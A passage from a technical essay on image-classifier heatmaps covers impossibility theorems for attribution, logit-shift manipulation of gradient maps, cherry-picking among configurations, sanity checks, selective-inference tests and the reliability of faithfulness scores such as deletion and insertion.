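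Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.6, the baseline is black, and someone wants to know whether brightening the pixel would raise the output. Models A and B both ignore every other pixel, and both output 0 when this pixel is black and 1 when its brightness is 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.7, model A's output rises from 0.9 to 1.1, while model B's falls from 1.1 to 0.9. Linearity allows us to consider the pixel by itself, and completeness then makes its score $1 - 0 = 1$ in both models. Every other pixel scores 0. The two heatmaps are therefore identical, even though brightening the pixel slightly would raise model A's output and lower model B's.

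The reverse also happens. If model A output 1 for black instead of 0, the pixel's score would fall to 0, even though the model would respond to small changes around 0.6 exactly as before. So we can't infer from a positive score that increasing the input raises the output, or from a score of zero that the model ignores the input.

The general theorem states that for any rule that uses only such scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour,

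$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where each term is the rule's worst-case rate of correct answers for one kind of behaviour. If a rule is guaranteed to recognise models like A at least 80% of the time, it can't guarantee more than 20% for models like B. A biased coin does equally well.

The theorem applies only if the baseline lies partly outside the range of small changes in question and the possible models include simple bent lines like A and B, as neural networks of moderate size do. For purely linear models the scores are informative. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, gives the correct answer if the change is small enough. Grad-CAM isn't complete either, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't show it is reliable. The theorem would hold even if only one complete and linear method existed, so it doesn't show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable,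 although Sarpong and Commey summarise it that way.

One objection is that trained networks may be better behaved than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of three collections of small images. For a sample of pixels, they measured how well heatmaps predicted whether raising the pixel's value would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the pixel at all. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient all did about as well as guessing. The experiment tested only single pixels, and people usually read heatmaps for regions, but the proof extends to groups of features.

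In another reply, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that linear summaries fail on highly non-linear models. That seems unfair, since models A and B need only a few linear pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* has its own impossibility result for simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features rather than individual features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that if retraining produces equally good models that rank two correlated features differently, no single ranking can be faithful to all of the models, stay the same across them and avoid ties.

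Scoring regions would still only show where the evidence is, not what it consists of. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) shows heatmaps for a "big nose" classifier and a "pointy nose" classifier. The heatmaps for both highlight the nose, although the two classifiers tend to respond in opposite directions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether the output ever changes by more than $\varepsilon$ when a pixel changes by up to $\delta$, one can try $n$ random changes. If the model's slope never exceeds $L$, the chance of detecting the sensitivity is at least

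$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five tries give a 92% chance of success. For a ten-pixel watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 tries are needed for a chance of over 90%, and the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

### The same probabilities, any heatmap

Heatmaps made from logits have a further problem. Lerma and Lucas based their case for differentiating probabilities on the fact that adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had drawn a more drastic conclusion from it. Let $f_i(x)$ be the logit for class $i$, let $g(x)$ be any function of the image, and define new logits $\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x)$. Then

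$$\frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{f_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{f_j}} = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}, \qquad \nabla \tilde f_i = \nabla f_i + \nabla g$$

The probabilities don't change, but every logit's gradient changes by $\nabla g$, which can be anything.

To see how bad this can get, let $T$ be a picture of a smiley face, written as one number per pixel value, and choose $g(x) = T \cdot x - f_{\text{dog}}(x)$. The new dog logit is

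$$\tilde f_{\text{dog}}(x) = f_{\text{dog}}(x) + T \cdot x - f_{\text{dog}}(x) = T \cdot x$$

The altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original, but its gradient map for "dog" is $T$, a smiley face, for every image. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this problem on a VGG19 network. Altering the logits in this way strongly distorted the Grad-CAM maps made from them but left the maps made from probabilities unchanged.

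If the model's output is the probabilities, the original and altered networks behave identically, so their behaviour can't determine which logit map is correct. But if the logits count as the output, the networks are two different functions, each with its own correct gradient. Both views are coherent, though in papers "the model's decision" usually refers to something closer to the probabilities.

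Srinivas and Fleuret ask why ordinary training doesn't produce smiley faces. They suggest that a classifier's logits also form a rough model of what images of each class look like, so the gradients partly reflect that model. When they trained an 18-layer ResNet to improve this rough model of images, the gradient maps became more structured and explanatory, although accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the rough model worse made the maps less structured and explanatory. If they are right, a crisp outline of a dog may show what the network has learned about how dogs look, not what it uses to tell a dog from a wolf.

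### Which claims need a single correct map?

If a heatmap is the only evidence that the classifier relied mainly on the dog's face, that claim depends on the heatmap being the correct one. If another defensible configuration highlights the grass, the claim loses its support, and the axioms can't restore that support until someone justifies a particular output, baseline and path.

The claim "Covering the face with a grey square lowered the probability of 'dog' from 0.9 to 0.4" doesn't require a correct heatmap, because it reports an experiment on the model and stays true whatever other heatmaps look like. Neither does a comparison of two networks under the same stated configuration, as long as the claim is about the quantity that the configuration measures.

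A heatmap that only suggests where to look also doesn't need to be the one correct heatmap. In the doctor and nurse case, the evidence of bias came from counting the men and women in the training photographs. The evidence that the horse classifier relied on the source tag came from cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car. Any heatmap that drew attention to the tag could have prompted that test.

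Claims that a model ignores something are the hardest to support with a heatmap, because a model can respond strongly to a feature whose score is exactly zero. Showing that a classifier ignores the background requires changing the background and checking whether the output changes.

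## What goes wrong when the most convincing heatmap is chosen from many?

Suppose again that a classifier recognises boats entirely by the water around them. Most heatmaps of a boat photograph will then colour the water, but each configuration has, say, a 5% chance of colouring the hull instead, perhaps because the hull has the strongest edges in the picture. Someone who tries a single configuration will probably see the water. Someone who tries $k$ independent ones will get at least one map of the hull with a probability of

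$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

If each map has an independent 5% chance of highlighting the hull by accident, the chance that at least one does is 40% for ten maps and 99.97% for 156, the number that Wall and colleagues could make from one image. The classifier is the same throughout, so a person who keeps making maps until one highlights the hull, then publishes it, has learned nothing about the classifier.

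### How many different maps are there in 156?

The 5% is only an illustration, and real heatmaps aren't independent. Trying two nearly identical maps gives hardly more chance of a lucky hit than trying one. What counts is the effective number of maps, meaning the number of independent maps that would give the same chance of at least one hit. If $p$ is the chance for one map and $P$ is the chance for the whole collection, then

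$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln(1 - P)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

If the 156 maps fell into 12 groups of near-copies, the effective number would be 12 and the chance that at least one lands on the hull would be 46%. If all 156 were copies of one another, the effective number would be 1 and the chance would stay at 5%. The list of settings isn't enough to tell which case applies. To find out, someone would have to make all the maps for many photographs and count how often at least one lands on the hull. If that happened for 30% of the photographs, the effective number would be about 7.

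Choosing the highest-scoring heatmap from many can also make a configuration look better than it is. A localisation score measures how well a heatmap covers the object. If these scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of 10 independent maps will score about 0.55 on average, and the best of 100 about 0.65, even when every configuration is equally good.

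Correlation shrinks this advantage too. An easy photograph raises all its scores together, and nobody can gain from that part by choosing among maps of the same photograph. If any two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected best score is

$$0.40 + 0.10\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 10 averages 0.48 and the best of 100 averages 0.53. Those 100 maps offer about as much room for luck as six independent ones. That is a big reduction, but it still turns a mediocre score into a noticeably better one.

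### Why choosing by eye is worse than choosing at random

If the boat researcher picked one of the ten maps at random, it would be misleading 5% of the time, and this rate would be the same for any number of maps. Choosing the map that looks most sensible raises the rate to 40%, because a single map that highlights the hull will be chosen even if all the others highlight the water.

Choosing by eye also discards the most useful maps, because when a model relies on the wrong evidence, a faithful map of it looks wrong. In the doctor and nurse case, a researcher who had searched for a layer that highlighted stethoscopes might have found one and never discovered the bias.

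One can calculate how much evidence a heatmap still provides after being selected from many. Suppose that a configuration highlights the hull 80% of the time if the model uses the hull, and 5% of the time if the model uses the water. Suppose also that the maps are independent, that the researcher shows a hull map whenever there is one, and that the reader initially considers the two explanations equally likely.

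| Maps tried | Chance of a hull map if the model uses the hull | Chance if it uses the water | How sure the reader should be that it uses the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% | 71% |
| 156 | over 99.9% | 99.97% | 50% |

After 156 tries, the reader should be exactly as unsure as before seeing the map. But a reader who sees only the published map can't tell which row applies, and will naturally assume the first.

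A researcher who tries up to ten configurations one at a time, stopping at the first map that looks right, still has the same 40% chance of ending up with a hull map. Stopping early may feel more innocent because the search might end after three maps.

### Would an untrained network have done as well?

In a real network, some of these lucky hits come from the image itself. An edge detector outlines a boat neatly without any classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for heatmap methods that behave like this. They replace the network's trained weights with random ones, regenerate the heatmap and compare it with the original.

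The gradient map for the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. For deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues randomise all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in a single layer while leaving the others unchanged. They also compare the heatmaps of a network trained on the real labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. In both tests, a heatmap that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network has learned.

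The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, are independent of the model's parameters and training data. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. According to the review, both methods had done well on other measures of quality, so they show that a heatmap can be convincing without being informative.

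Later work made the randomisation test look less decisive. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that leave gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomisation. For Integrated Gradients on an Inception network (a type of CNN), randomising the last layer brought the rank correlation with the original map close to zero. But the paper also found that the outcome depends on how one draws the random weights.

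*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome also depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a map has little else to colour, and the trained and random networks may produce similar maps for that reason alone. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A network trained to name the digit in such an image should give a different map from one trained to name the shape beside it. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this version, and the paper concluded that the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

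A faithful heatmap must change when the model's weights are randomised, but passing this test is far from enough to show that a map is faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) proposes an interpretable transformer, reports that its maps change a lot when the weights are random, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't establish that, because a program that used the weights as a random seed for colouring patches would also pass.

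Randomised networks could be more useful for judging a search. Someone who tried 156 configurations to find a map of the boat could repeat the entire search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy also produced a good map of the boat in 40% of photographs, a good map from the trained network would be weak evidence that the network relies on the boat. This test would show how often the search succeeds on a network that has learned nothing, but it wouldn't measure luck perfectly, since a trained network that relies on water may produce maps of the boat more or less often than an untrained one.

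*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a demonstration of the same danger. A brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity because the analysis tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper compares interpretability research with psychology during its replication crisis, when flexible analysis had produced many false positives. Psychologists responded with preregistration, larger samples and corrections for multiple comparisons, and the paper argues that interpretability researchers should build their own safeguards.

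### Configuration, image, model and claim

The boat researcher chose between configurations, but researchers can also choose which image to show, which trained model to explain, or what to claim about the result. Testing on fresh images solves only some of the problems these choices create.

Researchers often have to choose a configuration, and doing so doesn't inflate the reported score if they choose it on a set of development images and then report the results for all of a fresh set. If ten configurations each average 0.40 and one scores 0.55 on a development image by chance, its expected score on the next image is still 0.40. Choosing one configuration for a whole dataset also inflates the score less than choosing separately for each image. If a configuration's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across images, its average over 1,000 independent images has a standard deviation of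 about 0.003, so the best of ten equally good configurations would have an average only 0.005 too high.

Testing on fresh images doesn't remove the preference for plausible maps, however. If heatmaps from a certain layer highlight hulls because of the hulls' edges, they will do so in new photographs too. The score on fresh images is then an unbiased estimate of how often the heatmap highlights the boat, but it doesn't measure how often the model uses the boat.

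Choosing from even a few dozen images can make an unreliable method look reliable. If a method highlights the right object in only 20% of photographs, a researcher with 50 photographs to choose from has a better than 99% chance of finding four good examples for a figure. Hand-picked examples are fine in a figure that explains how to read a heatmap, as long as the caption says how they were chosen. But they are not evidence that the method usually works, which should be shown with a random sample of new images.

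The bias from choosing a model is harder to correct. If someone trains ten equally accurate networks and publishes the one with the clearest maps, fresh images will probably confirm that its maps are clear, because the clarity is a real property of that network. That is fine if the claim is only about that network, for instance because a hospital is about to install it. But a claim about which features of a tissue sample predict a tumour's response needs to be tested on newly trained networks, because the other nine may have relied on different features.

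Finally, a researcher can keep the heatmap and choose a claim to fit it. If the map is brightest on a dog's ears, the researcher can write that the model recognises the shape of the ears. If it is brightest on the muzzle, the claim can be about the muzzle, and if it is brightest on the grass, the claim can be that the model uses context. Since some claim would have fitted almost any map, the fit is not evidence that the claim is true. This is a reasonable way to come up with a claim, but to test it, the researcher has to fix the claim and decide what would count against it before looking at new images.

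The choices multiply. Ten configurations, 50 photographs and five training runs already give 2,500 pictures before anyone has written a caption.

### What research on selected explanations has found

The closest direct evidence comes from studies of other kinds of explanation. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) studied the choice of model. They define X-hacking as deliberately searching for a model that gives a desired explanation while keeping acceptable accuracy. A researcher who does this could justify each decision in peer review, but deceives readers by leaving out the alternatives.

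They used 23 tables of records with yes-or-no labels. For each table, they trained a standard model, used SHAP to find its most important feature, and checked whether more accurate models still ranked that feature in the top three. In about a third of the tables, every more accurate model they found kept the feature in the top three. In a similar share, almost every more accurate model pushed it out. A longer search tested the four most important features in each table, 92 in all, and failed to displace 20 of them.

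The direction of an effect could also change. In data on heart disease, some of the more accurate models gave a negative trend for height, while others, including the standard model, gave a positive trend or none. An analyst could publish whichever result supported the conclusion they wanted.

Credit could move from one feature to another without any loss of accuracy when the two carried nearly the same information, but not when the first carried information that no other feature had. Sharma and colleagues didn't test images, but hulls and water are redundant in this way if boats in the training set nearly always float. Two classifiers could then be equally accurate while one relied on the hull and the other on the water.

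Each explanation may still have been correct for its own model, but it is misleading to present one model's explanation as if the data allowed no other. The standard for a defensible model was also fairly low, since it only had to beat a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings.

Selection with the model held fixed is closer to the boat example. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an outside auditor could detect this kind of selection. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision. In the paper's fictional example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but doesn't mention that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

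They define an explanation as cherry-picked if a better one was available by the provider's own criterion, such as changing as few features as possible. In the loan example, changing only the applicant's gender is the better explanation by that criterion, so withholding it is cherry-picking.

Detection was difficult even when the auditor had the code. On census data, a simulated provider secretly avoided explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status. Ten cases were enough to expose the deception when the provider's stated criterion was the distance between the original record and the altered one. When the criterion was the number of changed features, which produces many ties, the deception was visible in none of the first ten cases and in eight of the first 100.

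Random variation also helped hide the cherry-picking, because changing the seed often made more difference than the cherry-picking did. Hinns and colleagues used different random seeds to make 100 paired comparisons between explanations that avoided sensitive features and explanations that could use any feature. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average, so they looked better by the usual measure.

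Two of their conclusions logically apply to heatmaps too. Rerunning a published configuration can confirm that it produces the published picture, but can't show what else the researcher tried. A vague criterion also makes selection easier to hide, and "looks reasonable" is so vague that almost any choice of heatmap can pass as the natural one.

Neither study examined image heatmaps, so their percentages can't substitute for the missing figures on heatmaps. Sharma and colleagues report no evidence of X-hacking "in the wild", and Wall and colleagues warn that authors could pick the most convincing map, intentionally or not, but don't measure whether they do. None of these studies measures how often researchers publish a heatmap because it looked better than the others they tried. It would be hard to count this from published papers alone, because they leave out the discarded maps.

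### Statistical tests that allow for selection

Selective inference is a statistical correction for testing a hypothesis that was suggested by the same data. Suppose that a program highlights a patch of an image only if its brightness is more than 2 standard deviations above the expected level, and that one highlighted patch is 2.5 standard deviations above it. Noise alone reaches 2.5 only 0.6% of the time, but the program highlights only patches above 2, and 27% of noise patches that exceed 2 also exceed 2.5. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.27 rather than 0.006.

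Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, applied this idea to heatmaps from CNNs. They used CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, and defined the salient region as all pixels above a threshold in the heatmap. Their null hypothesis is that, apart from noise, this region has the same average brightness in the image as in a reference image, such as a brain scan of a healthy person. A stricter version says that every pixel in the region is the same in both images, apart from noise.

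Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues adapted the method to ViTs in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024). They combined the attention matrices of all the layers and defined the attention region as the pixels whose combined attention exceeded a threshold. Their null hypothesis is that the average brightness is the same inside and outside this region, so the test needs no reference image.

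In both cases, the correction asks how surprising the difference in brightness is among images for which the network would have highlighted exactly the same region. For a test of average brightness, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Run the network, find the highlighted region and compute the standardised difference in brightness, $z_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Make this difference larger or smaller while holding the rest of the information in the image fixed.
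3. Rerun the network along the way and record the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of values at which the highlighted region stays exactly the same.
4. Compare the observed value with noise restricted to that set:

$$p_{\text{selective}} = P\big(|Z| \geq |z_{\text{obs}}| \;\big|\; Z \in \mathcal{Z}\big)$$

where $Z$ follows a standard bell curve if the null hypothesis is true. In the example of the patch, $\mathcal{Z}$ is everything above 2. For many CNNs, a computer can find $\mathcal{Z}$ exactly, because the network is made of straight-line pieces. A ViT isn't, so Shiraishi and colleagues search a fine grid of values instead.

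Both groups tried their tests on brain scans. The naive p-value treats the region as if someone had chosen it before seeing the scan.

| Null hypothesis | No tumour: naive | No tumour: corrected | Tumour: naive | Tumour: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miwa and colleagues: same average as the reference | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.0002 |
| Miwa and colleagues: every pixel the same as the reference | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.0015 |
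| Shiraishi and colleagues: same average inside and outside | 0.000 | 0.801 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Stronger evidence than these individual examples comes from simulated images of pure noise, where any significant result is a false alarm. With 1,000 such images in each setting, the corrected tests kept the false alarm rate to about the intended 5%, while the naive tests produced too many false alarms. Shiraishi and colleagues found that a permutation test, which compares the result with shuffled data, also produced too many.

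A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of possible hypotheses, did control false alarms but missed many real differences. These misses are expected, because an image with 256 pixels has $2^{256}$ possible regions, which lowers the threshold to about $4 \times 10^{-79}$.

Results on the scans are harder to interpret than results on noise. Even in a healthy brain scan, a region inside the skull will usually be brighter than the black background around the head. The null hypothesis that brightness is the same inside and outside the region may therefore be false without a tumour. In a healthy scan, a naive p-value near zero is a false alarm about a tumour, but it may correctly indicate a difference in brightness, which is what the test checks. Miwa and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing the same region in two scans, although healthy brains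 also differ from each other.

More importantly, neither test shows whether the model used the region, so neither measures the heatmap's faithfulness. A bright source tag in the corner of a photograph could give a tiny p-value even if the classifier ignored it, and a patch of fur that decided the classification could give a large one if it was as bright as its surroundings. The tests only add evidence that a highlighted region differs from its surroundings, which can be valuable to a doctor looking for tumours.

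The tests also don't correct for the researcher's choice of configuration, only for the network's choice of region. Under a true null hypothesis, each configuration still has a 5% chance of a corrected p-value below 0.05, so someone who tries ten independent configurations and reports the best has about a 40% chance of reporting a false positive. In principle, the calculation could allow for this by keeping only the images for which the same configuration would have been chosen. But a computer would have to apply the selection rule thousands of times, which it can't do if the researcher chose by eye.

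### Claims that could turn out to be false

Another response is to use heatmaps to form hypotheses and then test them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too heavily on intuition built from individual examples, and that this has sometimes led to illusory progress. Their two case studies are heatmaps and the practice of explaining a network through what its single neurons respond to. They want researchers to keep using intuition, but as a starting point for clear hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

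"The model looks at the boat" is a weak hypothesis by this standard. A heatmap that highlights the hull supports it, but a researcher who gets one that highlights the water may just try another layer instead of rejecting the hypothesis. "Replacing the water with grass will lower the probability of 'boat' by less than 0.1 in at least 90 of 100 new photographs" is much stronger, because it will fail if the classifier depends on the water, whatever colour scale the researcher chooses for the heatmap.

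As long as the prediction is tested on new photographs and nobody changes the threshold afterwards, it also doesn't matter whether the researcher tried 156 heatmaps before settling on the hull or simply guessed. This only works for a single prediction, or for a few with a suitable correction. Someone who writes down 20 predictions and reports only the one that succeeded is still selecting, but from predictions instead of heatmaps.

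Interventions also leave researchers with choices to make. Someone has to choose the grass that replaces the water, and a clumsy replacement might lower the score just because the picture looks strange. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which returns to the standard set by Leavitt and Morcos, finds that research based on interventions states refutable hypotheses more often than other interpretability work, but that these hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. For a claim that could guide debugging, it asks for a stable thing to intervene on, a predictable effect and clear criteria for success or failure. In the boat experiment, the researcher would have to say in advance how to cut out the water, what to put in its place and how large a drop in the score would count.

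## Can a faithfulness score choose the right heatmap?

Replacing the water in 100 boat photographs is slow. Faithfulness scores come from a cruder, automated version of the same experiment. A program removes the parts of an image that a heatmap highlights, runs the model again and computes a score from the change in the output. If these scores were reliable, researchers could score all 156 heatmaps and keep the best instead of picking one by eye.

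### How the scores work

Take a photograph of a dog divided into four patches, which show its head, its body, some grass and some sky. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. A deletion test blackens the patches one at a time, starting with the one that the heatmap ranks highest, and records the probability after each step. These are invented results for two heatmaps that rank the patches in opposite orders:

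| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| head, body, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| sky, grass, body, head | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The deletion score is the area under the curve that joins these points, with the share of the image removed running from 0 to 1. For the first heatmap, it is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.9}{2} + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{0.1}{2}\right) = 0.30$$

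The second heatmap scores 0.675. Lower is better, because the probability falls quickly when a heatmap puts the important patches first.

Insertion starts from an all-black image and restores the patches in the heatmap's order, so a higher score is better. For the first heatmap, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the second row of the table read backwards. Restoring the most important patches first produces the same images as blackening the least important first, in reverse order. Insertion minus deletion therefore compares a heatmap's order with its reverse. Here the difference is 0.375, and for a random order it averages zero.

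Faithfulness correlation selects pixels at random instead of following the heatmap's order. It adds up the heatmap scores of a random set of pixels, replaces those pixels and records how far the output falls. It repeats this many times and computes the correlation between these sums and the drops in output. A related score, the faithfulness estimate, removes successive groups of pixels and correlates their heatmap scores with the changes in output.

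The pointing game, which HiLRP's developers used, usually counts a hit when the heatmap's highest-valued pixel falls anywhere inside a box around the object. Other localisation scores measure how much of the heatmap falls inside an outline of the object. None of these scores requires running the model, and one could compute them even for a heatmap drawn by hand. They therefore measure plausibility, whereas deletion, insertion and the correlations are at least meant to measure faithfulness. Localisation tests faithfulness only when the images guarantee that nothing outside the outline can affect the output, as in the photograph grids of Rao and colleagues.

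### A heatmap that scored no better than chance

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) used deletion to audit heatmaps of semiconductor wafers. Each image is a 64×64 map of working and defective chips, and the models sort the maps into nine classes, such as a ring of defects around the edge. On a small ViT, attention rollout scored 0.221 on 198 test images, where lower is better. Grad-CAM on the same network scored 0.492, slightly worse than the 0.480 from removing pixels in random order.

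The 0.492 is probably the score of one broken configuration, so it is weak evidence of how faithful Grad-CAM is on ViTs at the layer that pytorch-grad-cam recommends. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer, and one of their figures shows a blank Grad-CAM map for this network. They treat the blank map as normal for a network that isn't a CNN. However, patch-average weights also produce a blank map at the output of the last block, because every patch gradient there is zero. A blank map doesn't rank the pixels, so the order of deletion is arbitrary and the score should be close to that of a random order.

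Grad-CAM did no better on the CNNs. It scored 0.486 on a ResNet-18, against 0.498 for random order, and 0.544 on a DenseNet-121, against 0.508 for random order. The ResNet's maps usually weren't blank, but they showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer. Low resolution is part of the problem, because on images this small, the last stage of Swin, the fourth network in the audit, has a grid of only 2×2 cells. Grad-CAM can therefore do little more than rank the quarters of the image.

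Random order is also harder to beat than it looks, because it scatters the removed pixels across the image. The ViT in this audit reads the image in patches of 4×4 pixels. Removing 10% of the pixels at random leaves a given patch untouched with a probability of $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%, so it affects roughly four patches in five. Removing the same number of pixels in one blob affects little more than a tenth of the patches. A coarse heatmap might therefore contain some real information and still only match a random order. A fairer control would be equally coarse, such as the heatmap of a different wafer. That control would also have revealed that the blob in the ResNet's heatmaps never moves.

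RISE beat all the other methods, with scores between 0.091 and 0.130 on the four networks. It makes its heatmaps by setting random parts of the image to zero and recording the probability, which is nearly what the deletion test does. This similarity gives RISE an advantage on the test, but it doesn't make its heatmaps wrong.

Some faithfulness scores guarantee a perfect result for one kind of heatmap. These scores remove one pixel at a time and correlate each pixel's heatmap value with the fall in output. An occlusion map made with single pixels and the same replacement colour consists of exactly those falls, so its correlation is always 1. Choosing a heatmap by this score therefore selects that occlusion map every time. This is reasonable if the question is what happens when single pixels are replaced with that colour, but the occlusion map already answers that question, so there is no need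 to compare heatmaps.

Deletion works poorly for classes defined by the absence of something. Attention rollout averaged 0.073 for wafers with a cluster of defects in the centre but 0.593 for wafers with no defect pattern, where the other networks also had high scores. Erasing chips from a clean wafer probably adds little evidence of a defect, so the predicted probability of "no defect pattern" stays high whatever the heatmap highlights.

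### Correlations close to zero

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks, from ResNet-50 to several kinds of vision transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Average faithfulness correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, where 1 would be perfect. The benchmark shares authors with HiLRP.

The settings may explain much of this. Each trial replaced 224 randomly chosen pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, so the output may hardly have moved. Each correlation came from just 20 trials. If two lists of 20 numbers have nothing to do with each other, their correlation still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

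$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20 - 1}} \approx 0.23$$

The measured standard deviation across photographs was about 0.22 to 0.25, so this version of the score is hard to distinguish from noise for a single image.

Averaging over 1,000 independent images should reduce the noise to about 0.007, so an average of 0.085 is unlikely to be independent noise alone. It might reflect a real difference, or the images might share some of their noise because the benchmark used a single fixed random seed. Either way, no method did consistently better. A Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank higher than others across the eight networks, gave a p-value of 0.57. Nishankar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the score doesn't discriminate between methods. But the test would give the same result if the score strongly favoured different methods on different networks, so it doesn't show that all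 the heatmaps are equally faithful. Nishankar and colleagues also limit their conclusion to these settings, which used 20 trials instead of the software's default of 100.

The faithfulness estimate produced larger values, but their signs changed between networks. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, a transformer that combines local and global attention. SmoothGrad scored 0.107 on ResNet-50 and −0.328 on MaxViT-S. Taken literally, the pixels SmoothGrad highlighted mattered more than the rest on ResNet-50 and less on MaxViT-S. The differences between methods were of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.055 after correction for testing five scores).

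The treatment of negative values may have contributed. Before scoring, the researchers took the absolute value of every heatmap and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. Suppose a heatmap gives three regions scores of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and removing each region lowers the output by exactly its score, so removing the second raises it by 0.4. The correlation between the scores and the drops in output is 1. Taking absolute values removes the minus sign from the second score, and the correlation falls to about 0.18.

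Localisation scores in the same benchmark looked much better, partly because the test was easy. The objects' bounding boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point had a good chance of winning the pointing game. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three networks. Another test measured the share of the heatmap's total that fell within the object's exact outline. On that test, Grad-CAM scored 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55 on the same three networks, against 0.18 for a random map.

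They conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely an artefact of the bounding box. This seems a little strong, because the stricter test changes the size of the scores much more than it changes which method wins. VarGrad ties with or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks under the stricter test, compared with four under the pointing game.

Changing the network matters more. Grad-CAM++ won the pointing game on 97% of images with ResNet-50 but on only 49% with ViT-B/16, below the rate for random points. The methods' rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 across all pairs of networks. A researcher who uses a score to choose a method on a CNN therefore learns little about which method to use on a transformer.

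### What replaces the missing pixels?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, were early to point out that faithfulness scores have settings too. They found little consistency in how papers calculated the scores. They trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 and replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours, starting with either the most important pixels or the least important. Such details significantly affected the measured faithfulness.

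They also distinguished a method's average score from the score of a single heatmap. To study single heatmaps, Tomsett and colleagues treated each photograph as a judge who ranks the methods, and measured how far the judges agreed. They used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every photograph produces the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than chance. They concluded that the scores could be statistically unreliable for individual heatmaps, and that different scores weren't measuring the same underlying property.

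Two sensible scores can disagree about the same heatmap. Suppose a model recognises a bicycle as long as it can see at least one wheel. Removing either wheel alone doesn't change the output, so neither wheel seems to matter. But a deletion score removes the wheels in succession, and the probability drops sharply when the second one goes. A heatmap that highlights both wheels therefore does well on deletion and badly on a score based on single removals.

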